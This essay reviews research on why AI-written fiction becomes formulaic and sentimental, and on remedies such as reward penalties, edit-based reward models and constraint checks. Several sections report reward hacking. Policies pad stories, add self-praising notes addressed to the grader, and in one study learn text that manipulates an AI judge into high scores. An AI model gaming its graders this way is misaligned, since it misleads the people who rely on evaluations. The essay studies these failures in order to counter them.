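Most of the other habits have little to do with sentiment. The policy moved towards grandeur and length at least as much as towards sentimentality. At step 40, GLM 5.2 flagged stories that raised the stakes to a cosmic scale, including one in which a sheep prevents the destruction of a continent. In other stories, characters delivered philosophical lectures, or the hero founded a movement that grew over decades into a global institution. Some stories contained garbled text with stray characters from other scripts.

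Length may also explain some of the sentimentality. Several of the habits make a story longer, and a reflective epilogue is an easy way to extend a story that has already finished. GLM 5.2's criticisms mention stories of well over 2,000 words, while the stories in LitBench's test set average 550. The reward model was therefore scoring texts far longer than most of its training examples, a situation in which extremal Goodhart predicts problems. It might reward sentimental endings themselves, or it might reward length, with sentimental endings serving as filler. Scoring the stories again with the epilogues removed, or replaced with unsentimental scenes of equal length, would help separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

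The paper also doesn't report how much any single habit adds to the reward. GLM 5.2 inferred the habits from batches of 32 stories and their scores. It had instructions to look for flaws in the higher-scoring stories, with "formulaic openers and closers" given as a typical pattern, so some of its findings may reflect those instructions.

The step numbers only roughly indicate when a habit began. GLM 5.2 could add at most one habit to the list every five steps, so a habit might have been common for a while before it was added. The policy in this run was also losing reward for the habits already on the list, and it may have developed some of the later ones as replacements.

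### Half a point off for each bad habit

Baldo and colleagues compiled the list in order to penalise the habits while training was still going on. They call the method Dynalize. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads two stories for each of 16 prompts and looks for flaws in those that scored above their group's average. A flaw becomes a penalty only if it turns up under at least two prompts. A smaller language model then checks every new story against the current penalties, and the reward becomes

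r(story) = r_RM(story) − λ · (number of penalties that apply), with λ = 0.5

where r_RM is the reward model's score. Suppose one piano-tuner story scores 11.0 but has a sentimental epilogue and an instant conversion, while another scores 10.4 and has neither. The first story's reward drops to 10.0, so training now favours the second.

Even with the penalty, a habit still increases a story's total reward if it raises the reward model's score by more than half a point. The penalty also has no effect once every story for a prompt has the habit. If all 16 stories end in a sentimental epilogue, each story's score and the group's average both fall by half a point, and the advantages stay the same. It therefore helps to catch a habit early, while some of the stories still lack it.

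This method accounts for repetition across prompts, which the usual reward ignores. GLM 5.2 is given stories for 16 prompts together, so it can detect a feature that is harmless in one story but tiresome when most of them have it. But the smaller model is given only one story at a time, so GLM 5.2 has to write a rule that applies to single stories. A rule against epilogues could therefore take half a point from a story that needs one.

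| | Reward model only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark score | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Average benchmark score, steps 150–200 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Benchmark score at step 200 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Average reward-model score, steps 150–200 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

In the run with penalties, the benchmark score fell only slightly from its peak and finished above the best score of the run without penalties. Stopping the run without penalties at its peak would therefore not have done as well.

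The last row shows how wrong the reward model had become, at least by the benchmark's standard. If two stories for the same prompt had these average scores, the Bradley–Terry formula would give a 78% chance that a reader prefers the one from the run without penalties, but GLM 5.2 scored the other run almost five points higher.

However, GLM 5.2 had also written the penalties, so stories that avoid what it penalizes should get better marks from it, whether or not anyone else would notice an improvement. The researchers ran the same comparison on replies by a model acting as a counsellor, where the penalties also helped according to two other AI judges. They did not use other AI judges for the fiction, and no human reader compared the stories.

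The evidence for the original decline does not have this flaw, because GLM 5.2 was not used in the run without penalties. That evidence is still an AI judge's opinion. But the AI judges in earlier tests tended to overrate elaborate machine prose, so a judge with the same bias would be more likely to miss a decline like this than to report one that didn't happen.

### Patching the reward model

The counselling experiment is also relevant to emotional writing, since a counsellor's reply must respond to a particular person's feelings. The reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. Without penalties, the score on an outside benchmark again rose and then fell, from a peak of 3.69 to an average of 3.39 near the end of training, on a scale from 1 to 6. The score for natural language and freedom from repeated phrases and templates fell by far the most, from 3.29 to 2.52.

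About 60% of replies came to begin with "Okay", up from almost none at the start. Others used stock expressions of warmth. When a client mentioned having ice cream with his wife after her dental appointment, the policy replied, "That is a really lovely image — I love how you framed it," though the client hadn't framed it in any particular way. With penalties, the policy instead asked whether they had gone somewhere special or had just been spontaneous.

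A more obvious fix would be to train the reward model not to reward these habits. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling only. They made about 15,000 new preference pairs, in which the preferred reply scored high and triggered no penalties, while the rejected reply triggered at least one. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so.

The new reward model did not solve the problem. A policy trained against it improved on the benchmark and then declined, just as before. The paper describes the new bad habits as mostly different from the old ones, and some look like overcorrections. GLM 5.2 flagged padding in the first run, and in the second it also flagged replies as short as "Night." Other habits persisted, such as asking several questions at once, which appears under the same name on the lists for both runs.

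The new reward model's accuracy on a test set was 78.6%, against 78.5% for the old one. Adding 15,000 pairs aimed at known faults had changed some of the habits the policy learned but barely changed the accuracy. It is unknown whether a story reward model would respond the same way, but nothing about the result seems specific to counselling.

### Stories that praise themselves

A policy can also pick up habits outside the story. Jia and colleagues trained two writing models from Qwen3-32B-Base, which had no post-training. They trained one with an ordinary reward model and GRPO, and the other, Writing-Zero, with the generative reward model that compares two responses and scores each out of 10.

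To turn these comparisons into rewards, Writing-Zero has the policy write a group of responses to a prompt, then picks one at random as a temporary reference. Each response earns +1 if the grader scores it above the reference and −1 otherwise. The algorithm discards the prompt if the reference beats or loses to nearly all the others, because so lopsided a result carries little information.

The model trained on the ordinary reward model wrote responses with a mean length of 1,872, against 1,292 for Writing-Zero (the paper doesn't state the unit). About 62% of the difference came from text explaining how well the response met the request, which had a mean length of 417, against 58 for Writing-Zero. In an invented example, a story about a piano tuner might be followed by "This ending uses restraint to convey the old man's grief, as you asked."

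A grader may recognise such a note more easily than restraint in the story itself. The policy's note resembles a moral stated outright in a story, except that it describes the story's merits to the grader.

The run with the ordinary reward model also had a worse failure, in which its responses at some points became largely unreadable. An evaluation model that Jia and colleagues had trained on their own test data gave the resulting model 2.83, compared with 3.84 for Writing-Zero. But on WritingBench, a public benchmark, the same model scored 8.87, the highest in the comparison, even though its training had visibly failed.

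The generative grader gave the better result in training even though it was less accurate. On a test set of creative writing pairs, it matched the recorded preferences 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the ordinary reward model. One possible reason for its better training result is that every win counts as +1, whatever the margin. A response that the grader wildly overrates gains no more than a narrow winner does, whereas an extreme score from an ordinary reward model can dominate the group. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because the two runs also used different training algorithms.

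Human raters compared only a later pair of models, which started from a model that had already learned from good examples. In 166 comparisons, they rated the pairwise method's response better than the ordinary reward model's in 28, worse in 18 and the same in 120. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance nearly one time in five, so the ratings are weak evidence that the pairwise method is better. The better starting point may have prevented the worst failures in both runs.

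The training data was mainly Chinese, and the tests mixed literary writing with workplace copy and social media posts. Jia and colleagues did not measure sentiment or plot variety, so their result applies to padding and self-praise but not to formulaic emotional writing.

### Winning over the second judge

All these experiments depend on a second measure of quality that the policy can't exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that another AI judge always provides one. The study used general instructions, not story prompts, and a design like that of Gao and colleagues. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, was the reference judge and scored about 164,000 responses. Smaller models learned to imitate its scores and then acted as graders in training. Some returned only a score from 0 to 9, while others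 reasoned before scoring.

Graders without reasoning led to ordinary reward hacking. Most policies eventually got nearly full marks from the grader used in training, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. Larger graders raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Neither did adding a KL penalty or giving the grader a rubric written by the reference judge for each instruction.

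With reasoning graders, both scores kept rising. The reference judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The reasoning graders seem to have solved the problem if we look only at these scores.

Liu and colleagues then read the policies' responses and found that the high-scoring text did little or nothing to carry out the instruction. Instead, it influenced the judge's assessment of the response. All 100 examples they examined from one policy used this strategy. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn against the strategy, but the judge still scored such responses highly.

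The strategy also worked on a judge that had no part in the experiment. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. In its creative writing category, this policy, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, though nothing suggests that its writing had improved. It ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, both far more capable models.

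Gao and colleagues had thought their own models too weak for this kind of adversarial Goodhart, but it occurred here in an 8-billion-parameter model after enough training. No reader would mistake the resulting responses for formulaic, sentimental stories. Strong optimisation against an AI judge can go beyond literary clichés if the policy finds outputs that score higher.

The successful reasoning graders had first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage, the reasoning graders led to the same rise and fall as the graders without reasoning. Imitating the reference judge probably gave the graders some of its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit the graders could also exploit the judge. Measured agreement with the reference judge did little to predict which graders would succeed. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement,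 the largest grader without reasoning scored about 88, or about 90 with the rubrics, and the best one with reasoning scored about 89.

The story experiment by Baldo and colleagues gives stronger evidence that optimising a story reward model made the stories worse than that the penalties made them better. A rising benchmark score can mean that the stories improved or that the policy found a weakness in the judge. The second possibility is a greater risk when the judge also helped shape the training, as GLM 5.2 did by writing the penalties. A falling score is harder to attribute to such a weakness, because a policy that had learned to fool the judge would have scored higher.

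## Released models and the training stage their habits come from

Training against a story grader can produce grand, overlong and sentimental fiction, but released models may have picked up their habits in other ways. Companies combine many kinds of training and publish little about most of them. Researchers can examine the stories these models write and, for a few open models, compare stories from successive stages of training.

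### What AI stories have in common

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared published short stories with AI stories on the same premises. The researchers took 10,272 stories from Books3, a collection of digitised books, and had a language model write a prompt of up to 120 words to match each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 then each wrote a story for every prompt, apart from 24 refusals in total. With the originals, this made 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words.

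The researchers drew the features to compare from the stories themselves. They had GPT-5.1 outline the characters, events and chronology of 600 of the stories, compare outlines that shared a premise, and propose questions that might distinguish the writers. After they merged near-duplicates, 304 questions remained, such as how often a story jumps across time. Gemini 3 Flash answered them for every story. Two people answered a sample of 240 and agreed with the model a little more (a mean kappa of 0.84) than with each other (0.74).

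A classifier could tell human stories from AI stories by these answers alone. Even without the questions about style, it reached a macro-F1 of 93.2%, a score that weights its performance on human and AI stories equally. The stories differ in more than wording. When the researchers had Gemini rewrite the clichés, purple prose and similar faults in 278 of its own stories, the score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

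The table shows the differences most relevant to emotion, endings and transitions, with the AI figures averaged over the five models.

| Feature | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Conveys emotion mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| Conveys emotion mainly by naming it | 29% | 8% |
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Resolves through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
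| Has no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Treats the protagonist's choices as morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| Jumps across time (1 to 5) | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| Uses flashbacks or flash-forwards (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.31 |

A model typically describes a tight chest and a cold sweat where a human author might write that a character felt afraid. Writing teachers often recommend showing a feeling over naming it, and the models follow this advice far more uniformly than published authors do. These figures don't measure whether the feelings are stock emotions. A tight chest can accompany grief specific to one story or grief that would fit any story, and none of the features in the table distinguishes the two.

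The evidence on endings is closer to the usual complaint. AI stories are more likely than human stories to have a narrator who comments on the theme and to end in understanding or acceptance. The invented piano-tuner ending does both. But about half of the human stories also have a narrator who comments on the theme, so the models are exaggerating a common feature of published fiction.

More surprisingly, AI stories jump across time less than human ones. A single "three months later" before a happy ending would barely affect the transition scores, so models could still overuse that device. Epilogues seem to be a habit of certain models rather than of AI fiction in general. Russell and colleagues found them characteristic of Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Gemini 3 Flash tended to draw out its endings. Baldo and colleagues' policy also added epilogues and time-skips as it trained against a story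 reward model, but nothing links Claude's epilogues to a reward.

Some of the differences may come from the prompts. The researchers asked for prompts that conveyed each story's theme, and one published prompt, about a forensic investigation, has the heroine's work "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead". A model that follows this prompt has to write an inner change, but the original author was given no such instruction. The kitsch study had a similar weakness.

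Story length could also account for part of the gap on particular features. The prompts specified about 6,200 words on average, but DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi wrote only about half that, which leaves less room for subplots and flashbacks. Length doesn't explain the overall difference, because the classifier did equally well on human and AI stories of matching length.

Russell and colleagues also measured how unusual each story was by its average distance from the 25 stories with the most similar answers. The human version was the most unusual of the six for 57.8% of prompts, compared with 16.7% by chance. Models wrote five-sixths of the test set, but 41 of the 83 stories in its most unusual 1%.

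On average, the five models resembled each other more than any of them resembled the human authors, which suggests that their formulaic writing did not come mainly from the quirks of each company's reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same data can reward different features, so those quirks should have led the models to develop different habits. Similar pretraining text, annotators with similar tastes, or training examples copied from one another's models would explain the resemblance better. Reward models may have more to do with the habits that set one model apart, such as GPT-5.4's use of gossip to drive the plot in 64% of its stories, compared with 44% to 55% for the other writers.

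### Stock phrases

Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, looked at repetition in sequences of up to four words. In one comparison, about 24% of the four-word sequences in *The Inner Life of an AI*, a 2022 memoir generated by ChatGPT, repeat an earlier one, against about 1% in an extract of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*, an American memoir. "Despite these challenges" appears 16 times in the ChatGPT memoir, and "I began to" appears more than 50 times.

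Massaro also remarks that models reuse favourite transitional phrases far too often. The main example is "as an AI", which occurs 110 times in the memoir, usually at the start of a sentence. This is weak evidence for formulaic transitions in fiction, because the phrase partly reflects the book's subject and connects sentences rather than scenes. The comparison is also between an early chatbot and a celebrated stylist.

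A second comparison uses about 8 million tokens each of human text and text by various models. The repetition rate is about 11% for the human text and 31% for the models' text. This is a fairer sample, although some of the gap could arise because several models answered the same prompts. The result agrees with Ismayilzada and colleagues' finding that "in the heart of the" recurs in short stories, but neither finding shows which stage of training is responsible.

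### How a reward for playfulness spread goblins

The best-documented case of a reward creating a habit in a released model involves a chatbot's word choice, not sentiment in fiction. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to check for it too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

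The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found that it was concentrated in responses using the optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with the personality as without it.

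The instructions alone could explain some of this, so OpenAI also examined the training. It compared responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. While trying to reward playfulness, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded mentions of these creatures as a sign of it.

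The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can spread such a habit further. The reward makes a word more common in the model's responses, developers train the model to imitate some of those responses, and the model becomes more likely to use the word. The imitation data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and the investigators also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics.

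In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. That model never launched with the personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its coding tool.

This is the company's own account, and it doesn't report repeating the training without the reward, which would settle the matter. The 76.2% figure shows which way the reward leans but not how strongly. The explanation is still persuasive because the clustering of the habit, the scores and the spread during training all point to the same reward.

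A formulaic ending would be much harder to trace than mentions of goblins. A program can count those mentions, and readers notice them because they are out of place in an answer about software. Sentimental endings have no fixed wording to search for, and they stand out less because many good stories have them.

### Models that judge their own writing

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has published more than most companies about how it rewards creative writing. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that comes from the model itself. K2 writes several responses to a prompt, then compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics. It first learns to judge responses from preference data. During training, Moonshot keeps updating K2's judgement with results from tasks that have checkable answers, hoping this will also improve how it judges subjective ones.

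The core rubrics describe a good assistant rather than a good story, with criteria for clarity and relevance, engaging conversation, and an objective tone. Moonshot's staff add other rubrics for particular kinds of request. To prevent reward hacking, two further rules forbid a response from opening with a compliment to the user or explaining why it is good. The second rule would exclude the self-praise that Jia and colleagues observed.

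*Kimi K2 Technical Report* acknowledges that these rubrics may favour confident, assertive responses even when a matter is ambiguous. In fiction, a preference for clarity might favour an ending that states its meaning over one that leaves it open, but this is speculation, since the acknowledged problem is overconfidence, not sentiment. K2 won 85.0% of comparisons in the creative writing category of Arena-Hard, but an AI judge picks the winners, and Liu and colleagues' small policy won even more often by manipulating the judge. In the *StoryScope* comparison, the later Kimi K2.5 had the fewest distinctive habits of the five models.

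Self-judging could also reinforce a model's habits with each round of training, if post-training makes the model both write more predictably and prefer predictable writing as a judge. The small models that Nik Khah and Bahreini studied did come to write more predictably, but their preferences as judges barely changed. The study covers seven checkpoints, or saved versions, of two model families. These run from the base model, before any post-training, through imitation to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. One family, OLMo-2, also has a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

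Each checkpoint wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, and the researchers discarded the empty ones, leaving 1,389 in total. Each checkpoint also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers measured a story's predictability by its surprise, the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each token. The table's last column shows how much a judge's probability of calling a story better changes when the story's surprise rises by one nat per token and its length stays the same. A negative number means the judge prefers more predictable stories.

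| Checkpoint | Surprise of its stories to the other family's base model | Effect of surprise on its choices as a judge (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 1.915 | −0.057 (−0.12 to −0.01) |
| OLMo-2, after imitation | 9.2% lower than base | −0.048 (−0.11 to +0.01) |
| OLMo-2, after DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.064 (−0.16 to +0.03) |
| OLMo-2, final | 7.7% lower | −0.069 (−0.18 to +0.03) |
| Zephyr, base | 2.105 | +0.024 (−0.01 to +0.06) |
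| Zephyr, after imitation | 24.9% lower than base | +0.023 (−0.02 to +0.08) |
| Zephyr, after DPO | 24.0% lower | +0.076 (−0.03 to +0.20) |

The two stories in a typical pair differ in predictability by about 0.4 nats. At that difference, even the final OLMo-2 judge favours the more predictable story by only about 3 percentage points, and the base model already had most of that preference. The data don't rule out a somewhat larger change from training, which could have moved the judges towards the predictable story by up to about 5 points on the pairs that differ most in predictability.

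When asked which text was "more creative", both base models nearly always preferred a story to the same words in random order, but none of the trained checkpoints did so reliably. Zephyr's imitation checkpoint chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". All seven checkpoints passed the same check when asked which text was "better". The wording of a rubric can therefore matter more than any preference for familiar text, at least in models this small.

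These results only partly address the concern about self-judging, because K2 judges its own responses and no checkpoint in this study judged stories written by models from its own family.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Rewards are only one possible source of formula in released fiction. The main alternatives make different predictions about when it should appear.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
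|---|---|
| Pretraining on conventional text | The base model already writes this way, and so do models from different companies |
| Imitation of examples written by other models | The habit appears at the imitation stage, and is stronger when the examples come from few sources |
| Prompting | The habit depends on the prompt, and people given the same prompt show it too |
| Rewards and preferences | The habit appears or grows during preference training or reinforcement learning, and graders score it higher |

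These explanations can all be partly right. The typicality bias theory holds that preference training amplifies whatever was already probable in the starting model. A model would then learn its clichés in pretraining, and preference training would determine how often it uses them.

Prompting affects what a story is about. In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a story by an unreleased model that he said had struck him. The novelist Jeanette Winterson praised it, while other readers found it overwrought. The story is full of mourning, but Altman had asked for a metafictional story about AI and grief, so we can't tell what subject the model would have chosen. A single story picked by a company also can't establish that a model has a habit.

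Nik Khah and Bahreini gave every checkpoint the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain why stories change between stages of training. In a later test, they told Zephyr's final model to write something it would give a probability of less than 10%. This instruction didn't make the stories less predictable, and the researchers thought the model had turned to melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms.

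### Which stage narrows the stories

In early work on summaries and general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's outputs more alike, both for a single prompt and across prompts. Later studies found the greatest loss of diversity at different training stages. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite one that found it in DPO for stories, another that found it in the reward stage for creative tasks, and a third that found it in imitation for reasoning.

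To find out why the answers differ, the researchers studied Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters, trained from the same base model by three routes. "Think" is first trained to imitate about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, then trained with DPO and reinforcement learning. "Instruct" starts from the checkpoint that Think reached after imitation and goes through the same three stages with a wider range of examples. "RL-Zero" goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the researchers generated 16 outputs and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table shows how much diversity changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

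| Route | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Imitating two models removed most of the diversity, leaving little for DPO to remove. With broader examples, imitation removed less, but DPO then removed much of what remained. The final diversity was nearly the same in both cases. Studies that attribute the loss to different stages may therefore all be right about the models they examined.

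Only one of the 15 tasks was story writing, but its results follow the general pattern. Sixteen stories by the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for sixteen stories by either the final Think or the final Instruct model. Yet the Think model's lexical diversity score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so a developer who checked only for repeated words would have concluded that the stories were becoming less alike.

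An AI judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories but did no better than the base model in these comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-training produced better stories "at the cost of formulaic variation".

Some of the lost variety may have been worthless. A base model's stories can differ because some wander or contradict themselves, and fiction has no answer key for removing these failures before measuring diversity. Nik Khah and Bahreini ran into this problem when they tried to produce less predictable stories of equal quality. They raised the sampling temperature, which makes improbable words more likely, and separately selected stories that were naturally less predictable. In a blind reading of eight pairs, they judged the more predictable story better in six,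 and three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic.

The stage comparisons support imitation more than pretraining or rewards as the source of these habits. The base models wrote more varied and less predictable stories than their successors, so conventional text in pretraining can't be the whole explanation. In OLMo-2, the stories' surprisal under the other family's base model fell by 0.18 nats per token at the imitation stage (95% interval 0.10 to 0.25) and didn't fall further afterwards.

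DPO does seem to have moved OLMo-2's writing towards a style typical of its model family, without making it more predictable to other models. Nik Khah and Bahreini also measured how much more familiar a story was to the family's fully trained model than to its base model. On this measure, OLMo-2's stories shifted by 1.00 nats per token (0.95 to 1.06) between the base model and DPO, with about 0.45 of that at the DPO stage. Zephyr's stories shifted less in the same direction, but the size of that shift is less certain because the model that wrote the last set of stories was also used in scoring them.

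Neither study tests rewards from a story grader, the kind that matters most here. Olmo 3's RL-Zero models had no reward for creative writing, and the reinforcement learning in the other two routes used answers that a program could check. RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily narrow fiction when the reward is unrelated to fiction. Baldo and colleagues' experiment, in which "galactic" spread to almost every story, is far more relevant to training against a story grader.

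The goblin case also makes it harder to treat imitation and rewards as competing explanations. GPT-5.5 learned from examples shaped by an earlier reward, so someone comparing its training stages might have attributed to imitation a habit that began with a reward. The same could be true of Olmo 3. Its Think route imitated QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which had been through their own post-training, so Olmo 3 could have picked up any habits that rewards had given those models.

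The stage at which the sentimental or moralising endings appear is also unknown, because both studies measured predictability or similarity, not emotion or plot. The questions from *StoryScope* could help, and answering all of them for 61,608 stories cost Russell and colleagues only about $1,600. The same questions could be asked about stories from each Olmo 3 checkpoint. If narrators began explaining the theme only after Olmo 3 was trained to imitate two other models, the next step would be to examine those models' stories, and then the rewards that shaped the models.

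## Trials of remedies

Developers have tried to fix formulaic writing at almost every stage, from the labels that train a grader to the prompt that a user gives the finished model. Many of these trials reported higher scores, but some of the evidence is circular. For example, Baldo and colleagues raised a benchmark score by penalizing bad habits, but the model that awarded the score had also written the penalties. Higher scores are more convincing when they come from readers, or at least from a judge that had no part in the training. The quality being scored also matters, because a story can earn a higher mark for coherence or length and still end on the same sentimental line.

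### Learning from editors

Most preference pairs compare two different stories, so a reward model can learn from any difference between them, including subject matter. Pairing a story with an edited version of itself leaves fewer differences. If a writer cuts the last two sentences of the piano-tuner story, the two versions have the same events and characters, and the preference can only concern the removed moral.

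In their 2025 paper *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu trained reward models on passages of machine prose that professional writers had edited for faults such as cliché, needless exposition and purple prose, treating each edited version as better than the original. They then had a language model produce several revisions of a text and used a reward model to choose among them. Nine experienced writers preferred the reward model's choices 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point.

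Experts made the final comparison, so this result isn't circular. But the reward model, WQRM, only selected from existing texts, which is a much weaker test of it than training a policy against it. WQRM may also not judge whole stories as well, since it did no better than guessing on StoryAlign's partly AI-labelled test. The experts' overall preference doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing sentiment.

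### A judge that learns from its mistakes

In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve an AI judge without training a reward model. The task was writing Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival or a friend buying a new car.

One language model writes bad greetings that are hard to tell from good ones, and a second model, the judge, labels each greeting good (1) or bad (0). When the judge mislabels one, a third model compares its verdict with the correct label and writes advice, such as giving more weight to emotional flatness. The advice goes into the judge's instructions. The finished judge then supplies the rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter model. Because no greeting can earn more than 1, the model earns no extra reward by adding more feeling to a greeting that already passes.

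For comparison, the researchers trained a reward model on preference pairs from a debate between AI models, in which one argued for a response and another against it. Human experts then rated greetings from each version of the small model. The table shows the share of greetings they considered excellent.

| Training | Common greetings, such as New Year | Less common greetings, such as a new car |
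|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model's | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Imitation of good greetings | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Imitation, then the reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Imitation, then the AI judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| The AI judge alone | 95.0% | 92.4% |

The large gain over the original model appears in the experts' assessments as well as the AI judge's. The AI judge's advantage over the reward model is much less certain. Every rate in the study is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests 500 greetings per model. If so, the best results for the two graders differ by about two greetings in one column and six in the other. The judge has a clearer practical advantage, since training with the reward model failed to converge unless the small model had first been trained to imitate good greetings.

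The correct labels are a bigger concern for literary quality. Wei and colleagues counted a greeting as high-quality if users had often clicked on it and copied it. People copy a greeting because it suits many recipients, which is close to the definition of a stock emotion. This may be right for a New Year message, but a model trained to judge stories with the same kind of label would learn to prefer generic emotion, such as grief that any widow might feel, over emotion specific to the character.

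The judge was also lenient. On a test set of 1,000 high-quality and 1,000 low-quality greetings, it accepted 97.7% of the good ones, but its precision of 78.54% implies that it also accepted about 27% of the bad ones. The excellence rate assesses each greeting separately, so it doesn't measure whether the greetings had become more alike.

### A quality score with a pass-or-fail check

Some developers add a second reward signal that the policy can't satisfy with style. Liao and colleagues combined their writing reward model with a check of explicit constraints, such as a word limit or a required format. A language model turns the prompt's requirements into a checklist, and a response passes only if it meets every item.

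It is hard to decide how large the penalty for a failure should be. Suppose the piano-tuner prompt asks for at most 500 words. Three stories get quality scores of 8, 8 and 3, but the second runs to 700 words. With the quality score alone, training would reinforce the overlong story as strongly as the first. Deducting one point wouldn't be enough, because its score of 7 would still be above the group's new average of 6.

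The method therefore calculates a deduction for each group:

δ = (n · v + n · γ − S) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of stories, k the number that fail the check, v the highest score among the failures, S the sum of all scores, and γ how far below the average every failure must fall. With γ = 1, the deduction is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4, which lowers the overlong story's score to 4 and the average to 5. Before any division by the standard deviation, the overlong story's advantage is −1 and the first story's is +3.

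The results for a 32-billion-parameter model show why relying on a single signal is risky. WritingBench scores are out of 10, and the third column shows how often the model's answer beat a reference answer chosen by experts. IFEval measures how often the model follows checkable instructions.

| Training signal | WritingBench | Wins against the reference | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.93% | 83.36% |
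| Quality score only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 80.41% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 82.77% |
| Simple average of the two | 7.13 | 6.40% | 84.04% |
| Calculated deduction | 7.93 | 11.56% | 86.65% |

When Liao and colleagues trained on the quality score alone, responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. Baldo and colleagues' stories also became too long. The deduction kept length under control. If sentimental epilogues partly serve to fill space, a word limit could reduce them, but the experiment did not examine endings.

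Much of the full method's lead over the simple average seems to come from a filter rather than the deduction. The filter discards groups in which every response scores very high or very low, or every response fails the check. Without it, the method scored 7.34 on WritingBench, only 0.21 above the simple average.

Claude models judged both measures of writing quality, while the training grader was Tencent's own reward model. Using separate models for training and evaluation is better than using one for both, although AI judges can share preferences. The human evidence is harder to interpret. In 200 comparisons of overall performance, people preferred the full method to quality-only training 45.5% of the time and to the simple average 33.5% of the time. Some of the other comparisons were ties, but the text doesn't give the number of losses. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75% without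 explaining it. Counting every comparison that the method did not win as a tie, worth half a win, would turn 45.5% into exactly 72.75%, but this would overstate the win rate if the method lost any comparisons.

People also gave marks for "content quality", but the preprint's appendix defines this mainly as accuracy, logic, depth and relevance, not emotion or style. In one of the preprint's examples, the prompt asks for a doctor's reply to a patient's thank-you letter and dictates the opening and closing sentences. The model trained on the simple average met this requirement, but the text between the two sentences was "overly formulaic".

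### Marking down the habits of machine prose

Rajendhran and colleagues addressed several of these habits more directly, by penalising them in the rubric itself. The item for generic language covers stock phrases and templated transitions. Another penalises explaining a moment the story has already shown, or describing a character's eyes as "glistening with unshed tears" in three separate scenes. A third penalises continuing well past the story's natural ending. The piano-tuner ending would lose points for its last two sentences under more than one item, though the judge is instructed not to penalise the same fault twice.

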